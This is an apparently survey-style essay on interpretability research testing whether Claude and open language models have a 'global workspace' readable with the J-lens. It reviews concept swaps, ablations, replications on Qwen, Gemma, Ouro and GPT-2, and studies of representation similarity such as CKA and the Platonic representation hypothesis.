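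None of this rules out a workspace, because a real one would also score highly on all three factors. But evidence for one has to come from results that the selection doesn't guarantee. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is therefore stronger evidence than any list of readable words. A push along the J-lens vector for "ant" raises the score of "ant" by construction, but the construction doesn't make a model answer that the animal has 6 legs.

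Another causal result is less convincing. Anthropic's researchers split vectors for intermediate concepts into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. *J-Space* reports that the inside part typically had only 10 to 15% of the variance but most of the power to redirect answers. The lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so the comparison already favored the inside part.

One way to answer the objection is to find the same concepts without the lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes researchers doing this by estimating concept vectors from average differences between activations. Interventions with these vectors worked in the same bands of layers as interventions with J-lens vectors, so the bands are unlikely to be an artifact of the lens.

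Ablations need a better control than random directions. A random direction usually has a small and inconsistent effect on the output, so removing it should do less harm than removing a J-lens direction, whether or not the model has a workspace. A fairer control would use directions whose effects are equally large but less coherent. The high-variance directions in Qwen3-14B come close, since most of them have effects about as large as those of the J-lens directions.

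Swapping experiments have to show that later layers compute with the new content. An ordinary swap cannot show this, because it changed the output to the new answer in every case for both He and Wu's relaying network and their recombining network. Their three-answer transplant test distinguished the two networks in all but one of 1,024 cases.

A related test in another of He and Wu's networks measured how widely a message is used. One message about who holds an object went to three modules, which contained information about people's locations, colors and access rights. After a transplant, all three gave the answer that matched the new person in 84% of cases, compared with 3% before. This resembles a broadcast much more than a single changed answer does.

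He and Wu also tried their method on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model produced a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. When they transplanted the representation of a new name, 71 of 128 answers combined that name with the model's own table, up from 12. The result shows that the method works on pretrained models, but it doesn't establish a general workspace, because they chose a place where the information was known to pass. Applying the method to J-lens vectors would be the natural next step.

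### Words, noise and small steps

The J-lens can also misrepresent the signals it does detect, because it averages many Jacobians and the average need not resemble any of them. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models and found that the average differed markedly from the individual matrices in its leading directions and their strength. The lens also relies on an approximation for small changes, but a swap can be large enough to switch neurons on or off.

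Errors in a concept vector matter more for editing than for reading. According to the review, removing an imperfect vector leaves part of the concept behind. Researchers can compensate by pushing in the opposite direction, but this also amplifies the vector's noise. A failed ablation may therefore mean the vector was poor, and damage from a strong ablation may be unrelated to the concept.

A model's normal behavior also doesn't fully determine the readout. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average Jacobian depends partly on how the model would respond to activations that never occur in practice, so two models with identical outputs can have different readouts.

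The lens's most visible limitation is that it reads only single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent "black hole" before it reaches the answer, "event horizon", but the J-lens could show only "black", ranked eighth, which could equally be part of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

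Their extension uses the model to complete such first tokens into candidate phrases. It then runs the model on each phrase in a fixed prompt, extracts a vector for the phrase, and compares this vector with the original activation. On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the extended J-lens put the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases for every model. Most failures therefore occurred because the candidates did not include the right phrase.

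The same method did considerably better with the R-lens, at 54.5%. *U-Space* notes that the released R-lens and J-lens differ only in how they calculate gradients. If that difference changes the number of concepts researchers find by half, a count of readable concepts is a poor measure of how much a workspace holds.

Differences in vocabulary cause a similar problem when researchers compare models. Researchers could read the signals for "what does this mean" in Qwen 3.6 27B only because that model has single Chinese tokens for the phrase. A model without such tokens could represent the same idea, but the J-lens would not show it.

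## Tests of a shared workspace in models of different sizes and makers

Because readable words are weak evidence of a workspace, the most informative tests change a model's internal signals and check how its answers change. Anthropic has run the most such tests, on its Claude models. Other researchers have repeated some of them on open models, where many of the swaps also work. They have had much less success reproducing selectivity, the finding that removing the workspace harms flexible reasoning far more than routine processing.

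### What the tests on Claude found

Anthropic asked for an outside review of its work, and *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* identifies the reviewer as Neel Nanda of DeepMind, which belongs to Anthropic's competitor Google. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes the main scientific claim as being that Claude has a "cognitive space" where it stores some intermediate results during a forward pass. He accepts this claim, but says he already suspected it and didn't need much evidence. He takes no strong position on whether the space resembles a global workspace.

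A cognitive space in this sense meets fewer conditions than a centralized bottleneck. It has to hold intermediate results that later layers use, but it could have a large capacity, and routine processing could depend on it as much as reasoning does. A replication may therefore confirm that a model has a cognitive space without settling whether it has a workspace.

The central test replaces an unspoken intermediate concept with another. For example, when Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, researchers measure how strongly its middle layers represent "spider" and "ant" and exchange the two values. The later layers then compute from the edited vector, which changes the number of legs Claude gives.

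Nanda found some of the more abstract cases especially hard to explain away. In one, an edit switched the end of a poem between "the coming fight" and "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so Claude apparently used the planned rhyme to choose that word. In another, Claude had to work out from a user's happy or sad reaction whether to repeat or switch a choice, and then whether that meant option A or B. The signal for "repeat" or "switch" was present at the full stop that ended the user's message, and the choice of letter depended on it. In multi-step arithmetic, the intermediate results appeared in successive bands of layers, in the order the calculation uses them.

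He was less convinced by experiments in which Claude wrote longer texts after an edit. For example, suppressing words about being tested may change Claude's behavior only because Claude no longer writes those words, which would otherwise influence what it writes next.

The evidence for selectivity appears in the commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, who ran no experiments but discussed the results with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the work. After the swap that replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello and the franc instead of the peseta as the former currency. It still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers removed all the strongest J-space signals, Claude kept most of its basic abilities, but its flexible reasoning got worse.

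Their exchange also led to new tests. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Removing the J-space impaired Claude's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache call this result preliminary. Long gaps also make the task harder, so almost any damage might impair those completions first.

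The other test avoids that problem. Claude read a passage that hints at a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for the hinted country. In the late workspace layers, this made Claude less likely to name the country under both instructions, as expected. In the early workspace layers, Claude could still name the country almost as well when told to, but it failed to avoid the country about five times as often. Removing a word's vector should make the word rarer, and general damage should also impair naming, so neither easily explains the early-layer result. The test is perhaps the best evidence that Claude uses an early J-space signal for deliberate control, but no replication on other models has included it.

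### Two replications on the same open model

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fitted their lens to 25 short texts and had to write new test questions to suit a weaker model.

Their tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded. A test of associations gave low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer per question and related words ranked much higher than the scores suggest. Swapping a concept the model was about to name had a weak but positive effect on its answer. Telling the model to concentrate on a topic made that topic more readable, which he calls a moderate success.

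Three other kinds of test gave worse results. On questions that take several factual steps, swapping the intermediate answer worked, but swapping the final answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were so easy that the model answered them in one step. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed altogether, which he attributes to either a mistake in the experiments or the model's weaker abilities. Much of the evidence that convinced him about Claude came from these three kinds of test. The results that carried over to Qwen are therefore mostly those that provide the least evidence about whether a model computes in several steps.

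Wang and Reid tested the same Qwen model with a lens fitted to 1,000 texts, and compared it with the looped models Ouro and Huginn. When they swapped the intermediate answer in two-step questions, the swap succeeded almost as often as in Anthropic's study (52%, compared with 54 to 70%). But answering Nanda's objection also requires comparing this swap with a swap of the final answer. The table shows some of their other tests.

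| Test | Anthropic's study | Qwen 27B | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports the concept swapped in for its own | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Model reports a concept injected from outside | yes | no | 31% | no |
| Topic readable when told to focus on it | yes | 38% | 77% | 28% |
| Topic readable without that instruction | less | 7% | 39% | 15% |
| Words from a list readable at once | about 25 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

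The first two rows differ in whether the model was already going to name something. Huginn nearly always reported the new concept when it replaced one the model was about to name, but reported none of 97 concepts injected from outside. Wang and Reid note that only Ouro's training scored the output after every loop. They suggest that this teaches a model to put new internal content into words, although the three models also differ in many other ways.

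Wang and Reid read the low word counts in the last row as a limit of the lens rather than strong evidence that the models have limited capacity. A larger model should hold more words, but the largest one here holds the fewest. When they reconstructed the activations from J-lens vectors instead of checking each word's rank, the number of words at least doubled in all three models, to between 2.0 and 4.9. Neither method measures memory, so limited capacity remains unconfirmed outside Claude.

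They also removed directions from the middle layers and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. In Qwen, 72% did when they removed the concept the question was about, and all did when they removed an unrelated word. Removing the ten J-lens vectors that best described each activation left 64% of the answers correct, compared with 97% for the vectors of ten random words. In Ouro and Huginn, the same operation left almost no answers correct, while the control left at least 88% correct. This shows that the answers depend on those signals. Random words are a weak control, though, because an activation contains little of them, so removing them changes it little. Wang and Reid also didn't measure how the removal affected routine prediction, which a test of selectivity requires.

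Nanda's team also compared how Qwen's layers arrange the same items. In Claude, this comparison shows distinct bands of layers. In Qwen, the bands were less clean, and the workspace region seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports a stronger objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who ran Anthropic's own code on open models and saw no clear division into input, workspace and output layers, which he regards as a refutation. His result counts against the idea that every model has the same three zones. But a workspace could meet all four conditions for a centralized bottleneck without sharp borders, so causal tests are more informative than the shape of the bands.

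### Smaller models

The widest test of small models comes from *JLence*, an informal code repository whose developer rebuilt the method from a written description and ran it on a laptop. It covers the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

Readouts worked in all four models. The developer asked each model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and tracked "Paris" through the layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth in layers 7 to 13, whereas it appeared in the logit lens only around layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, six layers before it appeared in the logit lens, with "France" close behind.

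Swapping France for China also changed several answers at once in the three models for which the repository gives figures. In Gemma-2-9B, the most likely capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Mandarin and the continent from Europe to Asia. As a control, the developer applied the same edit to questions about Germany, whose answers should not have changed. The answers stayed the same in Qwen2.5-7B but changed in the other two models, and Gemma gave Beijing as Germany's capital with a probability of 72%. In those two models, the edit seems to have replaced something like "European country" rather than France in particular.

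He and Wu report a more precise result from their experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B looks up a name in a table of codes. Transplanting a different name changed 72 of the model's answers. In 70 of these cases, restoring the original attention to the table undid the change, and installing the new attention pattern without the new name reproduced it. Random attention patterns did both in only 2 cases. Even a small model can evidently use internal content as a key to find something else.

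Selectivity did not reproduce at any size. On the two Qwen models, the developer of *JLence* removed the strongest J-lens signals at each position while the model wrote its answer. Reasoning survived and sometimes improved, because the edit also stopped the model from writing blanks as if it were filling in an exam. Removing equally many random directions did as much harm or more. On Gemma-2-9B, the developer removed a fixed set of 40 directions from layers 15 to 32:

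| Removed from Gemma-2-9B | Loss in multi-step reasoning | Loss in routine abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40 J-space directions | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| 40 random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The developer concludes that the J-space is not selective in this model, because reasoning suffered about equally whether J-space or random directions were removed. But removing the J-space directions harmed reasoning twice as much as routine abilities, while removing random directions harmed routine abilities more, which is partly what a workspace would predict. The control also looks wrong. Forty random directions out of Gemma's 3,584 contain only about 1% of a typical vector's squared length, so removing them should do little harm. The 43% loss suggests that the procedure disrupted the model in some other way, in which case neither row is much evidence for or against a workspace.

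The Spanish test gives a clearer negative result. When the developer replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Gemma-2-9B, the model named French as the language of the passage, as Claude did, but unlike Claude it also continued the story in fluent French. The same happened in both Qwen models. If the lens's averaging alone had separated naming from writing in Claude, as one objection holds, the small models should show the same separation. They don't, which suggests that Claude itself separates naming from writing more than the small models do, unless the edits to those models were stronger.

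A still smaller test produced the only complete failure. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The J-lens was worse at recovering the next word in all 11 layers of the small version and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. It was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should be its strength.

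This experiment includes no swaps or ablations, so it tests only the lens and not the workspace. It also uses GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. Its most useful finding is that leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text when fitting the lens improved the correct word's typical rank in early layers from about 8,320 to 408. Nanda's team left out the first four tokens because their vectors are very long, so massive activations can evidently spoil a lens. In *JLence*, the J-lens and the logit lens were about equally good in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at layer 19 of the 7B model the J-lens matched the model's next word 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The J-lens may therefore become useful only above a certain model size, whether or not smaller models have a workspace.

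### Pictures and robot arms

If a workspace is a general solution, it should also serve inputs other than text. Huang and Wang tested this on image-processing models from several families, including Qwen and Gemma. In one example, a model sees a Canadian flag and has to name the country's capital. The picture contains no word for Canada, so the model has to produce the concept itself. The researchers then replace the internal signals for Canada with those for Australia and check whether the answer changes from Ottawa to Canberra. Such edits could redirect answers that took several steps, and their effects on different tasks followed similar patterns across model families and sizes.

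The edits generally worked better when they covered many words for a concept instead of one. An image of a Canadian flag, for example, activates "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada, so removing only the direction for "Canada" leaves much of the concept in place. For one such image, "maple" ranked only 116th in the readout but was among the five words that contributed most to a reconstruction of the activation.

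*Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) applied the J-lens to G0.5, a robot model that writes a short plan before it moves an arm. Changing the side in the J-lens signals, for example from left to right, changed the side named in the plan in 88% of cases. If words and movements drew on one workspace, the arm should have followed, but its movements diverged from the plan.

This result could mean that the signal reaches the part that writes but not the part that moves, in which case it isn't a broadcast. It could also mean that movement counts as routine processing and bypasses the workspace, as some movement does in people. Dehaene and Naccache mention that visual illusions can affect what people report seeing without affecting how they reach for an object. The second reading is hard to accept here because a workspace should matter for a task like following an instruction to reach left. However,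 G0.5 has a hybrid design, and *Says Left, Reaches Right* cites earlier evidence that hybrid language models report an instruction through attention but follow it through their recurrent state, a second route that standard transformers lack.

### Size, method or the particular model

*JLence* attributes the missing selectivity mainly to size. On this view, small models use the same directions for everything, and only much larger ones separate reasoning from routine processing. This explanation is possible, since Anthropic's models are probably far larger than 9 billion parameters, but the other results don't improve consistently with size. The German control held in a 7-billion-parameter model and failed in a 9-billion-parameter model from a different maker. Ouro, with a tenth of Qwen's parameters, did better on most rows of Wang and Reid's table.

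Ouro also reproduced one of Claude's signs of selectivity better than the larger model, Qwen, did. Language models track the length of a line of text because this helps them predict where it will break. Dehaene and Naccache report that the count enters Claude's J-space only when a task requires it. Ouro showed the same pattern, with a readability score of 1.00 when Wang and Reid asked for the count and 0.09 when they didn't. In Qwen, the scores were 0.09 and 0. Qwen did better on a similar test with the language of a passage, which was always readable when the task required it and never otherwise. These tests show which signals become readable when a task requires them, but not what would fail without those signals.

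Differences in method explain more of the disagreement. For each input, Anthropic's researchers found the J-lens vectors that best reconstruct the activation. On Gemma, *JLence* used the same 40 directions for every input, which will miss most of a workspace whose contents change with the prompt. On Qwen, it chose the vectors that matched each activation most strongly, which tends to select the same concept several times. When Wang and Reid took the eight highest-ranked words in the readout, 30 to 37% of these lists contained near-duplicates, such as a singular and its plural. The reconstruction method produced near-duplicates in at most 0.3% of cases. Removing a dozen variants of one word is a much weaker intervention than removing a dozen different concepts.

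The number of directions removed can reverse a test's conclusion. Removing ten directions in Ouro's second loop left only 6 of 42 correct answers intact. Removing a single concept there left all 42 intact, which on its own would suggest that the loop contributes nothing. The later loops could restore one missing concept from the prompt, but not most of the workspace at once.

Differences in method can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the Spanish test used the same kind of swap on small models as on Claude and got the opposite result. Training and vocabulary may matter too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply Anthropic's ablation to several sizes of one model family, measure routine prediction as well as reasoning, and compare the damage with that from removing equally influential directions outside the J-space. No one appears to have done this.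 So far, the evidence that removing a J-space selectively impairs reasoning comes only from Claude.

### Claude compared with the brain

Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the outcome, because they helped develop the theory that Anthropic drew on. They call the discovery a landmark for research on consciousness but also list where the comparison fails.

Dehaene and Naccache see similarities in what the J-space contains and how Claude uses it. Its contents are reportable, though this is true by construction. Many circuits read and write them, and deliberate reasoning relies on them while automatic processes run elsewhere. Dehaene and Naccache were also struck by how "spiky" the activations are, with a few strong values and many near zero. They would expect this from a system of neurons that imitates discrete symbols, as they believe the human brain does.

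One difference between Claude and the human brain is ignition, the sudden jump to sustained activity across many brain regions when a faint image becomes just strong enough for a person to notice. Dehaene and Naccache at first found no evidence of such a jump in Claude. Anthropic then ran further analyses with ambiguous inputs and found that early layers represented the ambiguity, while later layers settled on one interpretation.

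In Wang and Reid's version of this test, a lower score means a sharper transition. Qwen scored 0.10, Ouro 0.55 and Huginn 0.76, so the sharp transition is not common to all three. A scrambled control in Ouro scored 0.24, a sharper transition than with the real input. A sharp transition by itself is therefore poor evidence of a workspace.

The brain's workspace also depends on loops that keep a signal active, and perhaps on specialized cells. A transformer instead passes information through its layers once, and its J-space shares neurons with everything else the model represents. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the text a model writes and reads back, could partly replace loops. Ouro and Huginn do reuse their layers, but they showed no clearer workspace than Qwen, so the lack of loops is probably not what limits ordinary transformers.

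Dehaene and Naccache also suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution that brains and artificial networks both arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse results and report on their own processing. This is the most ambitious claim of convergence in the literature on the J-space. Researchers can test it by checking whether a workspace appears in every model that learns to reason flexibly, regardless of its later training.

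### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions, preferences and worked problems. If the workspace came from post-training, similar workspaces in different assistants might only reflect similar post-training methods. Dehaene and Naccache report that Claude's base model, the model before post-training, already has a workspace. Post-training then adds the assistant's own point of view to the workspace's contents, along with what they consider early signs of self-monitoring.

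Wang and Reid's comparison of Ouro with its reasoning-trained version is consistent with the first part. The trained version reported injected concepts at the same rate as the original (31%), and removing ten directions from all the relevant loops again left no correct answers. The transition in the ignition test became sharper, from 0.55 to 0.20. Both versions start from the same weights, so the comparison shows that a workspace-like arrangement can survive further training, but not what produced it.

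Olmo 3 7B is better suited to that question because its developers have published versions from many stages of training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied one lens to the base model and to three later stages of post-training. Using the same lens makes the readouts comparable, but if a later stage represents a concept slightly differently, the word for it may weaken in the readout even though the model still represents the concept. The study treats its readouts as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

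A dataset on Hugging Face, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, covers earlier stages of training, with measurements from 24 points before post-training. At each point, it records how the lens at layer 20 acts on 32 random directions. These measurements can show when the lens settles into its final form, but not when a concept such as "spider" begins to affect the answer. Testing that would require swaps and ablations at each stage, along with a measure of how well the model reasons at that stage.

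## How similar the representations of different models are

Swaps and ablations test one model at a time. Other researchers compare models by checking whether their representations arrange the same inputs in the same way. They have found a good deal of similarity, which some interpret as convergence on a single best representation of the world. But untrained models also have similar representations, and even similarity that comes from training is weak evidence of a shared bottleneck.

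### Comparing models with different coordinates

Coordinate 357 in one model has no connection to coordinate 357 in another, and the two models may not even have the same number of coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by comparing relations between items. They run both models on the same items, calculate how similar each pair of items is within each model, and check whether the two sets of similarities match. Their score is called centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

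$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here each row of $X$ is one model's vector for an item, and the matching row of $Y$ is the other model's vector for that item, after subtracting each model's average vector. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size.

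A simpler measure counts shared nearest neighbors. For each item, researchers find the $k$ closest items in each model and count how many are on both lists. The table shows both measures for four made-up models with two coordinates each, using $k = 1$.

| Model | Cat | Tiger | Bicycle | Truck | CKA with A | Nearest neighbors shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | 1 | 4 of 4 |
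| B | (−2, 6) | (2, 6) | (−2, −6) | (2, −6) | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| C | (1.1, 1) | (1.1, −1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−1.1, −1) | 0.84 | 4 of 4 |
| D | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −3) | 0.22 | 0 of 4 |

In model A, the first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates small things from large ones. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in scale, so both measures treat the two as identical. In model C, animals and vehicles are closer together than in model A. Every item keeps the same nearest neighbor, but the change in distances lowers CKA. In model D, items are separated more by size than by kind, so the cat's nearest neighbor is the bicycle.

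Model D is also a stretched version of model A, but a measure that ignored all stretching would be useless for large models. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives the same score whatever a model has learned, once the model has at least as many dimensions as there are items.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, a capable enough model learns to represent the reality that produces them.

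Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks shared more nearest neighbors. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both models. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

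They give several reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Larger models are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For one idealized kind of model, which learns to tell whether two observations occur close together, Huh and colleagues prove that the best possible similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ is

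$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $f$ gives an observation's vector and $c$ is a constant. Two observations that occur together eight times as often as chance would get log 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. If every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, images and captions occur together with the same frequencies, so the best image model and the best text model have the same similarities.

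Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note, for example, that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also say that AI developers share preferences and hardware, which could make models similar for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

### What remains after correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. If researchers shuffle one model's items, so that every caption belongs to the wrong image, CKA should be zero. In practice, it averages

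$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two models use. With 1,024 items, two models that each use 100 dimensions get about 0.10 by chance, and two that each use 400 get about 0.39. Depth inflates the score further. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more layer pairs from which to pick a lucky one. The chance level for shared neighbors is only $k/(n-1)$, however many dimensions a model has.

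Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole comparison on shuffled items, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on local neighborhoods, or "who is near whom" as Brbić puts it in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, but not on a global arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

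The correction may have removed part of the trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new zero point depends on the layers that use the most dimensions, even if the best match is between other layers. If the number of dimensions those layers use grows faster with model size than the score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one. This happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family it hardly changed (0.93 to 0.89). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

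Shi and colleagues also found that a seemingly minor step, capping unusually large values before comparing models as Huh and colleagues do, can reverse the result. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, both CKA and shared neighbors rose with model size when values were capped (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84) and fell when they were not (−1.00 and −0.92). Massive activations are the most likely cause, because a few huge coordinates can dominate every similarity between items.

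Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 items are too few to test whether models agree on neighbors in detail. In such a small set, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a set of millions, the vision model may find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbors that the models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the size of the set, since the ten nearest items in a larger set are much closer together. Both explanations fit the view that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on details.

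These studies mostly compare language models with vision models, whereas a shared workspace would require similar representations across language models. A small test by Shi and colleagues is more relevant because it compared Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds. The share of neighbors the models had in common stayed almost constant as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 items. An earlier study found that versions of the same model have massive activations in entirely different coordinates, so models can have very similar neighborhoods while their internal coordinates differ. But these Pythia models share their design and training data, so they are far from independent.

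### Sixteen language models on the same problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families, including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral. Their main group had 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they checked some results on two larger models with 70 and 72 billion. Each model answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Usama and Chang recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and calculated CKA for all 91 pairs of models in the main group.

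Similarity was highest on the questions that most models got wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on questions that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. The two largest models showed nearly the same gap (0.901 and 0.839). If models became similar because they represent reality correctly, they should be most similar on the questions they get right. Mathematics did fit this prediction, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, but they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

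The researchers suspect that attention explains the other subjects. In six models, attention was more spread out on questions that fewer models solved (correlations of −0.41 to −0.48). A head that attends to everything about equally collects much the same information in any model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the attention and checking whether the similarity between models changed too.

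Similarity also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, and split each model at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. CKA averaged 0.875 before this "decision" point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a question similarly but work out the answer differently, and that research on early circuits should carry over between models while research on reasoning circuits should not.

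That conclusion needs more support. The first layer where a probe can predict success isn't necessarily where the model's answer becomes fixed. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. The decision point falls at a different depth in each model, so the lower value may partly come from comparing layers that don't correspond.

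A third experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a version with more questions. Usama and Chang infer that the shared information has little effect on the answers. But these directions indicate whether a model is likely to be right, which isn't obviously necessary for answering a question. The result therefore doesn't show that shared content needed for an answer, such as "spider", has little effect.

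### Why untrained models can be more alike

In a control comparison, Usama and Chang found that untrained models were, surprisingly, more similar to each other than trained models were. The average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The overlap in shared neighbors was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from the transformer design and that training drives models apart. Their control with untrained models shows that a high similarity score isn't evidence of a workspace by itself. It is less clear that the design is responsible, because the untrained models shared the same 800 input questions as well as the design.

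An untrained network can still preserve which inputs resemble each other. In an untrained transformer, the match scores between queries and keys are close to zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly, and the last position receives roughly the average of the question's token vectors. Suppose two questions have 100 distinct tokens each and share 60 of them. If every token has a random vector, the two averages have a cosine of about 0.6, whichever random vectors the model has. Two untrained models will therefore both represent these questions as similar because the questions share words. The questions come from four tests with different formats, so overlap in wording could produce much of the score.

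*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem in image networks. In the first layer, two randomized networks had a CKA of 0.99, while two related trained networks had only 0.95. Cui and colleagues then estimated how much of the similarity structure in each network came from similarities between the raw images, and subtracted that part. After this correction, the randomized pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The randomized networks were made by adding strong noise to trained weights, so they are not exactly untrained. The correction also matters most in early layers. Still, the example shows that trained networks can share more learned structure than randomized ones even when their raw score is lower.

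The same may be true of the language models. Training could replace similarities based on shared words with similarities based on meaning, and the score would fall if models agreed less on meaning than on words. The difference between 0.612 and 0.864 therefore doesn't measure how much similarity training adds or removes. It would help to apply the correction by Cui and colleagues to both groups, and to compare untrained transformers with untrained networks of a different design. If those networks agreed just as well, the agreement would come from the questions rather than the transformer.

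The number of dimensions can also inflate CKA in this comparison, as Gröger and colleagues found in theirs. The number of dimensions can't explain the shared neighbors, because chance would produce an overlap of less than 0.01. Similar wording can explain both the CKA score and the shared neighbors.

### Why similarity might peak in the middle

In multilingual models, a sentence and its translation have the most similar vectors in the middle layers. Researchers have also found workspace-like signals in these layers, so the two findings might have a common cause. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve a workspace.

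They built pairs of artificial languages on the assumption that every sentence has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom, and that languages share only the upper levels. The best possible method for predicting the next token in such a language, belief propagation, works up from the observed tokens to the abstract content and then down to the next token. If each layer of a network carries out one step of this method, the middle layers handle the abstract levels that both languages share, and the first and last layers handle language-specific details.

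Small transformers trained on these languages had the predicted peak in the middle. The peak also appeared between two separate transformers that had each learned only one of the languages. In real language models, each layer mostly repeats what the previous layer contained. The theory predicts that subtracting the predictable part should leave the newly computed content, which should be more similar across languages. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in existing models.

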